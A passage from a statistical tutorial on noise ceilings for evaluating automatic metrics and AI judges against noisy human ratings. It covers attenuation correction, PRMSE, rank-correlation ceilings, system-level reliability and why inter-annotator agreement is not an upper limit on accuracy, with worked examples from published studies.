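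Setting both the true correlation and the evaluator's reliability to 1 gives the noise ceiling, √0.75 = 0.866. This is the correlation an evaluator would reach if it output the true scores. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no other evaluator can do better. An evaluator's scores depend only on the output, so they can't covary with the noise in the ratings, and their covariance with the reference comes entirely from the true scores. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that covariance to the product of the standard deviations of the evaluator's scores and the true scores. An evaluator reaches the limit only if its scores are an increasing linear function of the true scores. The result applies to expected performance over all the outputs the test set could have contained, so an evaluator can still exceed the ceiling by chance on a particular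 sample.

The ceiling is the square root of the reference's reliability, so a noisy reference has a ceiling higher than its reliability. For the eight-rating means that Kolling and colleagues computed, the ceilings are between 0.85 and 0.92, although the lowest reliability is 0.72. Doubling the translation panel to twenty raters would raise the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.93 and the metric's raw correlation from 0.65 to about 0.69. The expected corrected correlation would stay at 0.75 because the metric hasn't changed.

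### The missing square root

A common mistake is to treat the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. For the translation metric, this makes a large difference:

| Assumed maximum correlation | Measured correlation as a share of it | Apparent share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.866 (root of the reliability) | 0.75 | 56% |
| 0.75 (the reliability) | 0.87 | 75% |
| 0.60 (correlation between half-panels) | 1.08 | 117% |

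Only the top row is correct. If the reliability, 0.75, is used as the maximum correlation, a metric that misses 44% of the explainable variance appears to miss 25%, and a perfect metric scores 0.866/0.75 = 115% of the maximum. This error multiplies the share of explainable variance a metric appears to capture by 1/reliability, so it grows as the data get noisier and doubles the share at a reliability of 0.5.

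*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* is about this mistake. It explains that split-half reliability looks like a correlation but is the largest share of variance a perfect model could explain. Its systematic literature review suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one. A published claim that a model reaches 90% of the noise ceiling is therefore hard to interpret without checking how the ceiling was computed. If a correlation was divided by the reliability, multiplying the result by the square root of the reliability corrects it.

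Reliability is easily mistaken for the ceiling because it is also a correlation, but it is the correlation between two equally noisy references. *Classical Measurement Errors* gives a short proof that reliability equals the square of the correlation between either reference and the true score. A developer can therefore compare the metric's correlation to the square root of the reliability, or its squared correlation to the reliability, as long as the two scales aren't mixed.

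*‘Normal’ hearing thresholds and fundamental auditory grouping processes predict difficulties with speech-in-noise perception* leaves out both the square root and the Spearman–Brown step when it calculates its noise ceiling. Participants did a listening task in two blocks, and the study plots the correlation between the blocks, 0.69, as the ceiling. But its later analyses use the average of the two blocks, which has a reliability of 0.82, so a noiseless predictor could reach 0.90. The study's predictors were other hearing tests with noise of their own, which lowers the correlation they could reach. If they were as reliable as the averaged task, the limit would be 0.82, still well above 0.69.

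Loose wording can spread the mistake even when the calculation is right. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people how strongly they associate phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" with women, men and non-binary people. They then compared the average ratings with the answers of 16 language models. In the text, they call the intraclass correlation of the averages a "natural upper bound" on a model's correlation, but their equation and plots correctly use its square root.

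### A real case with a small discrepancy

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts how safe a street feels, to suggest more reassuring walking routes. A vision-language model describes a street image, and a classifier uses the description to label the image low, neutral or high risk. To test the classifier, they collected 3,669 five-point safety ratings of 494 images. Its predictions correlated at 0.262 with the images' mean ratings.

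Over 2,000 random splits, the two halves of the ratings correlated at 0.356 on average, which gives a reliability of 0.525. The paper reports the ceiling, which is the square root of this reliability, as 0.737, but the correct value is 0.725. This raises the corrected correlation from the paper's 0.355 to 0.362. A ceiling of 0.737 would require a reliability of 0.543. Projecting the paper's single-rating reliability (0.138) to its average of 7.4 ratings per image gives almost exactly that value, so the reported ceiling may come from a different version of the calculation. The discrepancy matters little here because sampling error is much larger. The 95% interval for the raw correlation runs from 0.169 to 0.334, or from 0.23 to 0.46 after correction.

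The average of 7.4 ratings causes a somewhat larger problem. Sixteen images had about 64 ratings each, while the others had between five and six. The harmonic mean, the appropriate average for noise, is about 5.7. Using it raises the reliability of a single rating to about 0.16 and the ceiling with ten ratings per image from the paper's 0.78 to about 0.81. Parkinson and colleagues warn that their projection is approximate because the number of ratings varies.

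The low reliability of a single rating also explains most of the gap between the classifier's correlation with individual ratings and its correlation with the means. The correlation with individual ratings is only 0.125, less than half the other. Dividing it by the square root of the single-rating reliability, 0.16, gives 0.31, fairly close to the 0.36 from the means.

The raw score is also low because the classifier gives only three different scores, while the ceiling of 0.725 applies to evaluators that can give any score. Suppose the true scores follow a normal distribution. A classifier that puts every image in the correct third would correlate at 0.89 with the true scores, and so at 0.65 with these mean ratings. A judge that can only pass or fail an output, and does so perfectly at the median, would correlate at 0.80 with the true scores. The attenuation correction doesn't undo this loss,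 and it shouldn't if users will get the same coarse verdicts.

Parkinson and colleagues also tried a second version of the system, which scored 44% higher on their development benchmark. On the street images it reached 0.250, statistically indistinguishable from the first version's 0.262. Correction multiplies both figures by 1.38, so it doesn't help separate the two systems. The paper suggests that a shared external limit could explain why two such different systems score alike. Rater noise is unlikely to be that limit, since both systems are far below the ceiling. The training data, which the paper also mentions, is a more likely one, because both systems learned from the same 49 labeled images, collected elsewhere.

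### Should the correction remove the evaluator's noise too?

The corrections so far remove only the noise in the human ratings. When the evaluator is also random, the full attenuation formula allows a two-sided correction, which divides the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Suppose an AI judge replaces the translation metric. Judge A also correlates at 0.65 with the reference, but it samples its answers, and two runs over the same outputs correlate at 0.80. Judge B is less consistent:

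| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation with the reference | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between two runs | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Corrected for rater noise only | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Corrected for rater noise and judge noise | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The two corrections rank the judges in opposite orders because the one-sided figure estimates how well a single run of a judge tracks the true scores, while the two-sided figure estimates how well the average of infinitely many runs would track them. For a developer who calls the judge once per output, the relevant figures are 0.75 for Judge A and 0.58 for Judge B, so Judge A is the better choice. Citing Judge B's two-sided figure of 0.91 would overstate how well its single runs track the true scores.

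The two-sided figure is still useful for deciding how many runs to pay for. Multiplying it by the square root of the reliability of an average of $m$ runs gives the expected correlation between that average and the true scores. With five runs, this correlation is 0.82 for Judge A and 0.80 for Judge B. With seven or more, Judge B is slightly better.

In research the two-sided correction is often the right one, because the question is about something more general than one noisy measurement. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* correlates how well neural networks predict brain scans with how easily people recognize synthetic sounds that the networks treat as equivalent to natural ones. Both are measured on limited groups of participants, and the noise from either group is irrelevant to the question. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei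 and colleagues (2026) ask whether networks trained on images make more human-like choices than networks trained on abstract codes. They estimate reliability on both sides by splitting 20 people into groups of ten and six training runs of each network into groups of three. Their question is about a type of network, so differences between training runs count as noise. For a company that deploys one trained reward model, those differences are not noise, because the quirks of that model's training run affect every score it gives.

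A deterministic evaluator can also be noisy. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* passes sounds through fixed networks and uses regression to predict brain responses from the networks' activity. The regression was fitted to noisy scans, so another scan would have produced different predictions. The study therefore divides the squared correlation by the product of the responses' reliability and the predictions' reliability. *From sound to source* uses the same correction. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* predicts activity in one part of the brain from activity in another, so the noise enters through the model's inputs. The study notes that its ceiling then depends on the model. This makes models harder to compare, because a model that amplifies the noise in its inputs gets a lower ceiling and may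 seem to perform well relative to it.

By contrast, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* makes no correction on the model side, setting the networks' reliability to 1 because they are deterministic. This is consistent with the audio studies because the reliability here describes the networks' own responses to images, which would be identical on a repeat. Likewise, the one-sided and two-sided corrections give the same result for an AI judge whose scores never change between runs.

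A two-sided ceiling also makes it easier to misplace a square root. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions of each of several networks to predict how authentic images look to people. They took the average correlation between versions as the network's reliability, and computed the ceiling as $\sqrt{r_{\text{human}} \times r_{\text{model}}}$. This is correct if $r_{\text{human}}$ is the reliability of the ratings. But they describe the formula as combining the model's reliability with the "human noise ceiling", which they had already defined as a square root, so it is unclear whether they took the root of the human part twice. With a rating reliability of 0.75 and a model reliability of 0.90, the correct ceiling is 0.82, and taking that root twice would give 0.88.

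*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* computes a two-sided ceiling for individual brain-scan participants and trained networks. It rearranges the leave-one-out formula to get a lower bound on each participant's reliability, $r^2/\text{rel}_{\text{group}}$, where $r$ is the participant's correlation with the average of the others and $\text{rel}_{\text{group}}$ is the reliability of the group average.

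### PRMSE

Even a perfect corrected correlation doesn't show that an evaluator gives the right scores. A metric that rates every translation two points too high has the same correlation as it would without that error. The error doesn't change how the metric ranks translations, but it matters if the developer uses the scores directly, for instance to reject every translation below 3 out of 5.

PRMSE, or proportional reduction in mean squared error, takes such faults into account. Researchers use it to test systems that score essays and spoken answers. It compares the evaluator's squared error against the true scores with the error from giving every output the average true score:

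$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(M, T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Nobody observes the true scores, but the noise variance can again be subtracted. Rater noise is unrelated to both the true scores and the evaluator, so it adds the same amount $V_E$ to the squared error against the reference and to the variance of the reference:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(M, Y) - V_E}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - V_E}$$

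In the translation example, suppose the reference has a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is noise. If the developer first rescales the metric to fit the ratings as closely as possible, its squared error against the reference is 1 − 0.65² = 0.58. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.33, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.33/0.75 = 0.56. This matches the earlier 56% because rescaling has removed the errors that don't affect a correlation. If the rescaled metric then scored every output half a standard deviation too high, the squared error would rise by 0.25 and PRMSE would fall to 0.23, but the corrected correlation would still be 0.75. A larger offset would make PRMSE negative, meaning that giving every output the average score would be more accurate than using the metric.

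Language models can fail in this way while correlating moderately well with people. Wan and colleagues asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B to rate on a seven-point scale how likely someone is to say that a man has a given physical attribute. The base version's ratings correlated at 0.45 with the average human ratings, and the instruction-tuned version's at 0.44. Their root mean squared errors were 2.97 and 2.11 points. Individual human ratings of men had a standard deviation of 1.87, and averages vary less than individual ratings. Predicting the overall average human rating for every attribute would therefore have produced an error below 1.87, so PRMSE is negative for both versions. The instruction-tuned version is clearly closer to the human scale, although the two correlations are almost the same.

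Computing PRMSE requires an estimate of the noise variance $V_E$, but not several ratings for every output. If each output has one rating, the developer can collect a second rating for a random subset, estimate $V_E$ as half the average squared difference between the two ratings, and use that estimate for the whole dataset.

### Why rank correlations have no exact correction

Researchers often report a rank correlation, because they care mainly about order or because the scores have an odd scale. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the scores' ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of output pairs that have the same order in both sets of scores, minus the share that have opposite orders. Many studies apply the attenuation formula unchanged to these measures. For example, *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* measures how strongly brain cells respond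 in two tasks, then divides the Spearman correlation between the tasks by the square root of the product of the two within-task correlations.

The derivation doesn't apply to ranks, because the rank of a noisy score is not the true rank plus independent noise. Noise can only move the best output down and the worst output up. Its effect also depends on how close the true scores are, since a little noise can reorder many outputs with similar scores but won't change the rank of an output whose score is far from the rest.

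How much this matters depends on the measure and on the data. If the scores in the translation example follow a normal distribution, there are exact formulas for converting ordinary correlations into rank correlations, so the attenuation formula can be checked against the right answers:

| | Ordinary correlation | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between half-panels | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
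| Metric with reference | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Metric with true scores, by the attenuation formula | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Metric with true scores, actual | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Ceiling, by the attenuation formula | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Ceiling, actual | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The formula is accurate enough for most purposes with Spearman's correlation, but it is seriously wrong for Kendall's tau, where it gives a ceiling of 0.76 although a perfect metric would score only 0.67.

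Spearman's correlation can also mislead if the scores form clusters. Suppose half the translations are fluent and half are garbled, with tiny differences in quality within each half. Every panel separates the halves perfectly but orders the translations within each half almost at random. The Spearman correlation between two such panels is 0.75, so the attenuation formula gives a ceiling of √0.75 = 0.87. A metric that outputs the exact true scores reaches only 0.75, because its ordering within each half is almost unrelated to the panel's. A cruder metric that gives one score to every fluent translation and another to every garbled one reaches 0.87. Adding raters would barely help until the noise in their averages was as small as the differences within each half, although the Spearman–Brown formula predicts an immediate improvement.

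For a rank correlation, simulation is a safer way to find the ceiling. The developer draws true scores from a distribution that fits the data, adds noise with the estimated variance, and computes the rank correlation between the true and noisy scores. The result depends on the chosen distribution, so it is worth trying several, including one with clusters if the ratings are clustered.

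## Why does the ceiling change with the outputs and systems compared?

Reliability is a ratio of variances, so it depends on how much the outputs differ in quality as well as on how noisy the raters are. In the earlier example, four people rated each summary in a varied set. The true scores had a variance of 1 and the noise in the averaged ratings had a variance of 0.25, which gave a reliability of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.89. If the same people rate summaries from several equally good systems, the noise variance is still 0.25, but the true scores might have a variance of only 0.1. The reliability is then 0.1/0.35 = 0.29 and the ceiling is 0.53.

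Psychologists call this range restriction, and it also lowers the corrected correlation. Suppose an evaluator outputs the true score plus an unrelated error of its own with a variance of 0.25. Its raw correlation with the average ratings is 0.80 on the varied set and 0.29 on the similar set. Dividing each by its ceiling gives corrected correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. The correction removes the effect of rater noise but not the effect of the evaluator's own errors, which lower the correlation more when the outputs are alike. A lower corrected correlation on a subset is therefore not evidence that the evaluator makes larger errors there.

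When researchers choose outputs by the evaluator's own scores, a standard formula predicts the effect. Let $r$ be the correlation on the full set, and $u$ the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the full set. If the relation is linear with the same scatter everywhere, this kind of selection changes neither the slope nor the scatter, and the correlation in the sample is:

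$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.65 falls to 0.39 in a sample with half the spread, and rises to 0.79 in one with 50% more.

### Speech quality on clean and distorted clips

Cumlin tested DNSMOS Pro, a neural network that predicts how good speech sounds, on 2,500 clips from a dataset called NISQA, with five human ratings per clip. He computed the ceilings with ρ-Perfect:

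| Clips | Correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

On all clips, DNSMOS Pro explains 84% of the variance that any model could explain. Much of that variance may come from obvious differences between clean and badly distorted speech, so the figure doesn't show that the model can rank clips of similar quality. On clean clips, the lower ceiling accounts for part of the drop, but the model still leaves 42% of the explainable variance unexplained, which Cumlin considers a possible area for improvement.

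For bursty distortions, he concludes that both a better model and more reliable ratings would help. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten ratings per clip would raise the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.81, but without a better model, the expected correlation would only rise from 0.39 to 0.45.

DNSMOS Pro's errors may be no larger on bursty clips than on the full set, despite the gap there. If rater noise has the same variance on every subset, the ceilings imply that true scores vary about a tenth as much on bursty clips as on the full set. The variance of the model's errors, after rescaling its scores to fit each subset, would then be 60% smaller on bursty clips. The errors would be larger there only if the noise variance on bursty clips were more than about 2.5 times its average over all clips. That is possible, since people may disagree more about an intermittent fault. Reporting the variances would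 settle the question, which correlations and ceilings can't do because both are ratios.

### Averaging over a system's outputs

Developers often want to know which of several systems is better, so researchers also correlate the systems' average scores. Suppose the variance is 0.05 between the systems' long-run averages, 0.5 between the outputs of one system, and 1 for the noise in one rating. A single rating of a single output has a reliability of 0.55/1.55 = 0.35 and a ceiling of 0.60. For an average over $m$ outputs with $k$ ratings each, only the differences between systems count as signal:

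$$\text{rel}_{\text{system}} = \frac{V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{system}} + V_{\text{output}}/m + V_{\text{noise}}/(mk)}$$

With 100 outputs per system and one rating each, the reliability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005 + 0.01) = 0.77, and the ceiling is 0.88. The 0.005 in the denominator is sampling variance, which arises because a sample may happen to contain a system's better outputs. If the systems were more alike, with a variance between them of 0.005, the reliability would be only 0.25, and raising it to 0.77 would take 1,000 outputs per system.

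Adding more raters per output doesn't reduce the error that comes from which outputs were sampled. With a budget of 1,000 ratings per system, rating each of 1,000 outputs once gives the system averages a reliability of 0.97, while rating each of 100 outputs ten times gives 0.89. For comparing single outputs, the second plan raises reliability from 0.35 to 0.85. A dataset that ranks systems well can therefore be a poor test of how well an evaluator scores individual outputs.

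In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) split the variance of human ratings in this way for translations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Even if a perfect annotator gave every output its true score, her average for a system would still depend on which outputs she saw. They found that BERTScore, a metric that uses a language model to compare a translation with a human one, ordered pairs of systems as accurately as 600 ordinary ratings per system or 300 perfect ones. Eliminating rater noise thus only halves the number of ratings needed, which implies that noise and real differences between outputs contribute about equally to the variance of a rating. Even with a perfect annotator, reliably detecting a difference of 1 point on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, and the top five Chinese–English systems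 in 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

### When the metric and the raters score the same outputs

The metric and the raters usually score the same 100 outputs, so a sample that happens to contain a system's better outputs raises both averages. The ceiling of 0.88 was calculated as if the choice of outputs affected only the human average. When both score the same outputs, a metric that outputs the true scores reaches √(0.055/0.065) = 0.92, which is above that ceiling.

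The shared luck can also make a metric look informative when it is useless for comparing systems. Suppose a metric perfectly measures how each output compares with the same system's other outputs, but gives every system the same long-run average. Its averages over the 100 outputs would still correlate with the human averages at about √(0.005/0.065) = 0.28.

The ceiling depends on how researchers split the ratings. If both halves of the panel rate the same outputs, chance differences due to which outputs were sampled count as signal. In the example, this split gives a reliability of 0.85 and a ceiling of 0.92, which is the right limit for reproducing the human averages on those outputs. If the two halves rate different outputs, the reliability is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.88, which is the right limit for a metric that scores a separate sample.

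A metric can easily score outputs that people haven't rated. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recommend averaging its scores over the whole test set. They studied summaries of news articles, with a test set of 11,490 articles and human ratings for only 100. Using the full set reduced the variance of the metrics' system averages by about 99%. It also narrowed the confidence intervals for the system-level correlations by 51% on SummEval, which has ratings for 16 systems, and by 16% on REALSumm, which has 25. They argue for this because it is more precise and because researchers compare systems on full test sets anyway. It also removes nearly all the shared luck, so in the example above a perfect metric's correlation would drop from 0.92 to 0.88 without the metric getting any worse.

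### How well can human ratings rank real systems?

To see how stable the human rankings are, Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of the rated articles and ranked the systems on each. Even with 100 articles per sample, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only about 0.80 to 0.85. If the system scores are normally distributed, a perfect metric would have a tau of about 0.86 to 0.89 with the ranking from one sample.

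Wei and Jia express the limit as an accuracy on pairs of systems. They resampled the ratings behind 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarization systems. They estimated that even a metric that always picks the better system would disagree with the human ranking on about 5% of pairs. This estimate is probably too low, because resampling treats the observed ranking as the truth. If two systems are equally good, a fresh set of ratings would reverse their observed order half the time, but the resampling method would put the error at 25% on average.

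Wei and Jia estimate that removing noise from the human ranking would lower BERTScore's 10.2% disagreement on the translation pairs by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the roughly 5 points one might infer from a ceiling of 95%. Computing BERTScore on unlimited outputs as well would lower the disagreement to 8.6%. Removing the noise has little effect because it mostly affects pairs of nearly equal systems. BERTScore is also close to guessing on those pairs, so wrong human labels add about as many agreements as they remove.

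Those close pairs are the ones developers usually care about. On SummEval, Deutsch and colleagues report a tau of 0.77 for BERTScore over all pairs of systems, but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. For ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, the tau is 0.45 over all pairs and 0.08 over pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other. The papers they surveyed reported an average improvement of 0.5 points.

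These figures rest on only 24 pairs of systems, the closest 20% of SummEval's 120. A tau of 0.42 means that about 17 of them agree with the human ranking, and 0.08 means about 13. The ceiling for close pairs also depends on the metric that selects them. If the metric is perfect, the pairs it scores closest are nearly equal in quality, and human ratings can hardly order them. The pairs that a poor metric scores closest may differ a lot in quality, so rater noise explains less of ROUGE's low score than it would for a better metric.

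System-level correlations are also imprecise because each system is only one data point. On SummEval, the 95% interval for the system-level correlation of ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, runs from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested several ways of computing such intervals on three datasets. When they resampled only the articles, the 95% intervals contained the system-level correlation on held-out systems and articles just 58% to 70% of the time. Resampling both systems and articles raised this to 82% to 98%. An attenuation correction divides both ends of the interval by the ceiling, which widens it, so the correction doesn't make up for having few systems.

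### The same metric at two levels

A metric can rank systems well but score single outputs badly. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found low sentence-level correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings of generated text, and argued that the sentence level matters more because it helps developers analyze errors. Part of the difference comes from averaging, which reduces the random errors of both the metric and the raters. In the running example, a metric whose errors have a variance of 2 would correlate at 0.28 with single ratings, but at 0.79 with the system averages when it scores the same 100 outputs. Averaging doesn't reduce a metric's consistent error on one system, such as a preference for its style.

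The 2025 WMT competition tested metrics on whole systems and on single translations. For systems, it used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly the human ratings and the metric's scores favor one system over another. For single translations, it used accuracy on pairs of translations of the same text, with an adjustment for ties. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that AI judges did best on systems, while three older metrics that compare translations with a human one did best on single translations. They call the second result surprising and don't have a full explanation. Part of the reason could be that the AI judges' errors are large but mostly random, so they shrink when averaged over many translations.

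Two features of the competition affect its ceilings. To maximize differences between systems, the organizers had people rate only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. This uses the raters' time well but probably makes the metrics look better than they would on ordinary text. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, each translation received two human ratings, so the organizers can treat one rating as a metric and test it against the other. Like the automatic speaking scorer described earlier, a metric can beat this human benchmark and still be far below the ceiling.

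### Human and AI ratings of 25 language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses by giving 25 language models 20 prompts five times each. Three AI judges rated the responses on five traits, such as guardedness (how cautious a response is), but skipped models from their own developers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, with about three ratings per response. Across single responses, human and AI ratings correlated at between 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness. Across the averages for the 25 models, using the same 300 responses, the range was 0.38 to 0.78:

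| Trait | Reliability of human ratings, single responses | Reliability of human ratings, model averages | Human–AI correlation of model averages, same 300 responses | Human–AI correlation of model averages, AI ratings of all 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
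| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Averaging raised the reliability for four traits but lowered it for verbosity. With only 25 models, the drop could be chance, but it could also be real. Averaging reduces the noise, but it also removes the differences between one system's outputs, and the remaining differences between systems may be small. People rated only about 12 responses per model, which may be too few to reduce the noise enough to make up for this. In the running example, 12 outputs with three ratings each would give a reliability of 0.62 for single outputs and 0.42 for system averages.

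For guardedness, the model averages have a ceiling of √0.62 = 0.79, and the AI judges' correlation of 0.78 on the same 300 responses is close to it. The correlation fell to 0.63 when Contreras used the judges' ratings of all 2,500 responses. He had estimated the reliability by splitting each model's ratings at random, so most responses had ratings in both halves, and much of the chance variation from sampling those responses counted as real differences between models. The ceiling therefore suits the comparison on the same 300 responses but is too high for the one that uses all 2,500. The 0.63 better indicates how well the judges would rank the models on new responses, although its 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.84.

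Contreras also chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the AI judges' scores, and he warns that this raises agreement. If this selection made the standard deviation of those scores 25% larger than among all 2,500 responses, the range formula would put the correlation for guardedness across single responses at 0.51 instead of 0.60. The drop from 0.78 to 0.63 doesn't measure this effect, because the human averages come from the widened sample in both cases and switching to all 2,500 responses also removes most of the shared luck.

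## Is agreement between annotators an upper limit on accuracy?

Datasets are often published with the rate at which two annotators agree, and many researchers treat this rate as the best score a model could get. They reason that if people agree on only 70% of pairs, no evaluator can match their labels more often than that. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, make a version of this claim their main hypothesis. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six statements of it, some by prominent researchers in language processing. They and a professional literature search service looked for its origin, but neither found a paper that establishes it.

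In the opening case, the raters agree on 68% of pairs, but a perfect evaluator matches each of them on 80%, so their agreement is not an upper limit on accuracy.

Treating agreement as a ceiling can lead researchers to collect new data they may not need. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the example of SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how similar words are. Its creators collected it partly because models had reached human agreement on the older datasets, and they concluded that those datasets could no longer guide improvements. If agreement isn't the ceiling, the older datasets may still have been useful.

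### From agreement to the ceiling

Suppose a share $p$ of all raters prefers the first response in a pair. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both pick the first response, which has probability $p^2$, or both pick the second, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. The best an evaluator can do against one rater's label is to pick the response that most people prefer, and it then matches with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Let $d = |2p - 1|$ be the margin of the majority, which is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous. Averaging over all pairs gives:

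$$A = \frac{1 + E[d^2]}{2} \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + E[d]}{2}$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so the ceiling is at least $A$. The average of $d$ also can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, which is $\sqrt{2A-1}$. Together these give:

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement is therefore the lowest value the ceiling can have, which is the opposite of the common claim.

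| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling equals the agreement rate when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. With 73% agreement, they would be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split on 54%. No evaluator can do better than chance on the split pairs, so the best possible score is 46% + 27% = 73%. The ceiling is highest when every pair has the same margin, as in the opening case. With 73% agreement, 84% of raters would then prefer the same response on each pair, and an evaluator that always picked the preferred response would score 84%.

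Real data usually falls between these two limits. If the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, two raters agree on 67% of pairs and the ceiling is 75%. The limits are never more than 12.5 points apart, but that gap can determine whether a score of 73% is perfect or mediocre. Locating a dataset between them requires several labels per pair, or other information about how disagreement is distributed.

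When raters can choose among more than two labels, such as when ties are allowed, the ceiling is still at least $A$ and at most $\sqrt{A}$. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a similar upper limit on annotators' average accuracy against an unobserved true label. That average accuracy is also the score a perfect evaluator would get against their labels. The proof assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The bound uses the average agreement over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator's perfect agreement with herself, so it is loose for small panels. For three annotators who agree with each other on 68% of two-way choices, it gives 89%, compared with 80% from the formula above.

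### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the two raters and the test labels are independent random draws from the same population. Suppose the raters in the opening case discuss every pair and submit a joint answer, which is still right 80% of the time. They now agree on 100% of pairs, but the ceiling is still 80%. Agreement between experts can also exceed the ceiling if the test labels come from less careful crowd workers.

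The upper limit can fail too, if the same two people supply all the labels. Suppose each strictly applies her own rule, and the rules agree on 80% of pairs. An evaluator that gives their shared answer where they agree, and either answer where they disagree, matches each of them on 90% of pairs on average, which is slightly above the 89% in the table. The formula also assumes that the evaluator has no information about whose label it has to predict, which matters when groups of raters want opposite things.

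Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, shows how much the best score a classifier could get can depend on the assumed pattern of disagreement. Using 343 web pages that people had labeled for controversy, he simulated the best possible AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random controversial page above a random uncontroversial one. The median AUC was 0.639 when he assumed that every label is wrong with a probability equal to the overall rate of disagreement. It was 0.890 when the simulated classifier instead copied one of each page's actual labels and he scored it against their average.

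The first assumption can't be right, because a published classifier had already reached 0.856. It treats a 36% disagreement rate as a 36% error rate, but in a two-way task, raters who are each wrong about 23% of the time disagree that often. Foley concludes from the higher figures that the dataset can't support further improvement. But the simulated classifier behind the 0.890 is itself a single noisy annotator, so a classifier that predicted the consensus could score higher.

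### Systems that score above human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen also asked the search service for systems that had scored above human agreement. They narrowed about 100 papers to 6, which covered 20 such systems, mostly in biomedical language processing. Nearly all the papers measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Across the 20 systems, median human agreement was 0.75 and median F1 was 0.84.

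These are valid counterexamples, but they are little evidence of how often systems beat agreement, because the search selected for them. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't due to chance, since agreement and F1 correlate at 0.81 across the 20 systems. The selection alone would produce much of that correlation. Pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 correlate at 0.5 if you keep only the pairs in which the second number is larger. When Boguslav and Cohen add the systems that scored below agreement, the correlation drops to 0.51.

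Some of the 20 systems also scored higher than annotator agreement for reasons other than averaging out noise. In one paper, a third person had reviewed the annotators' work and settled the final labels, which are probably more accurate than any one annotator's. Another paper is about detecting lies in trial data, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. If the right answers come from evidence other than viewers' guesses, agreement between viewers doesn't limit a system's accuracy.

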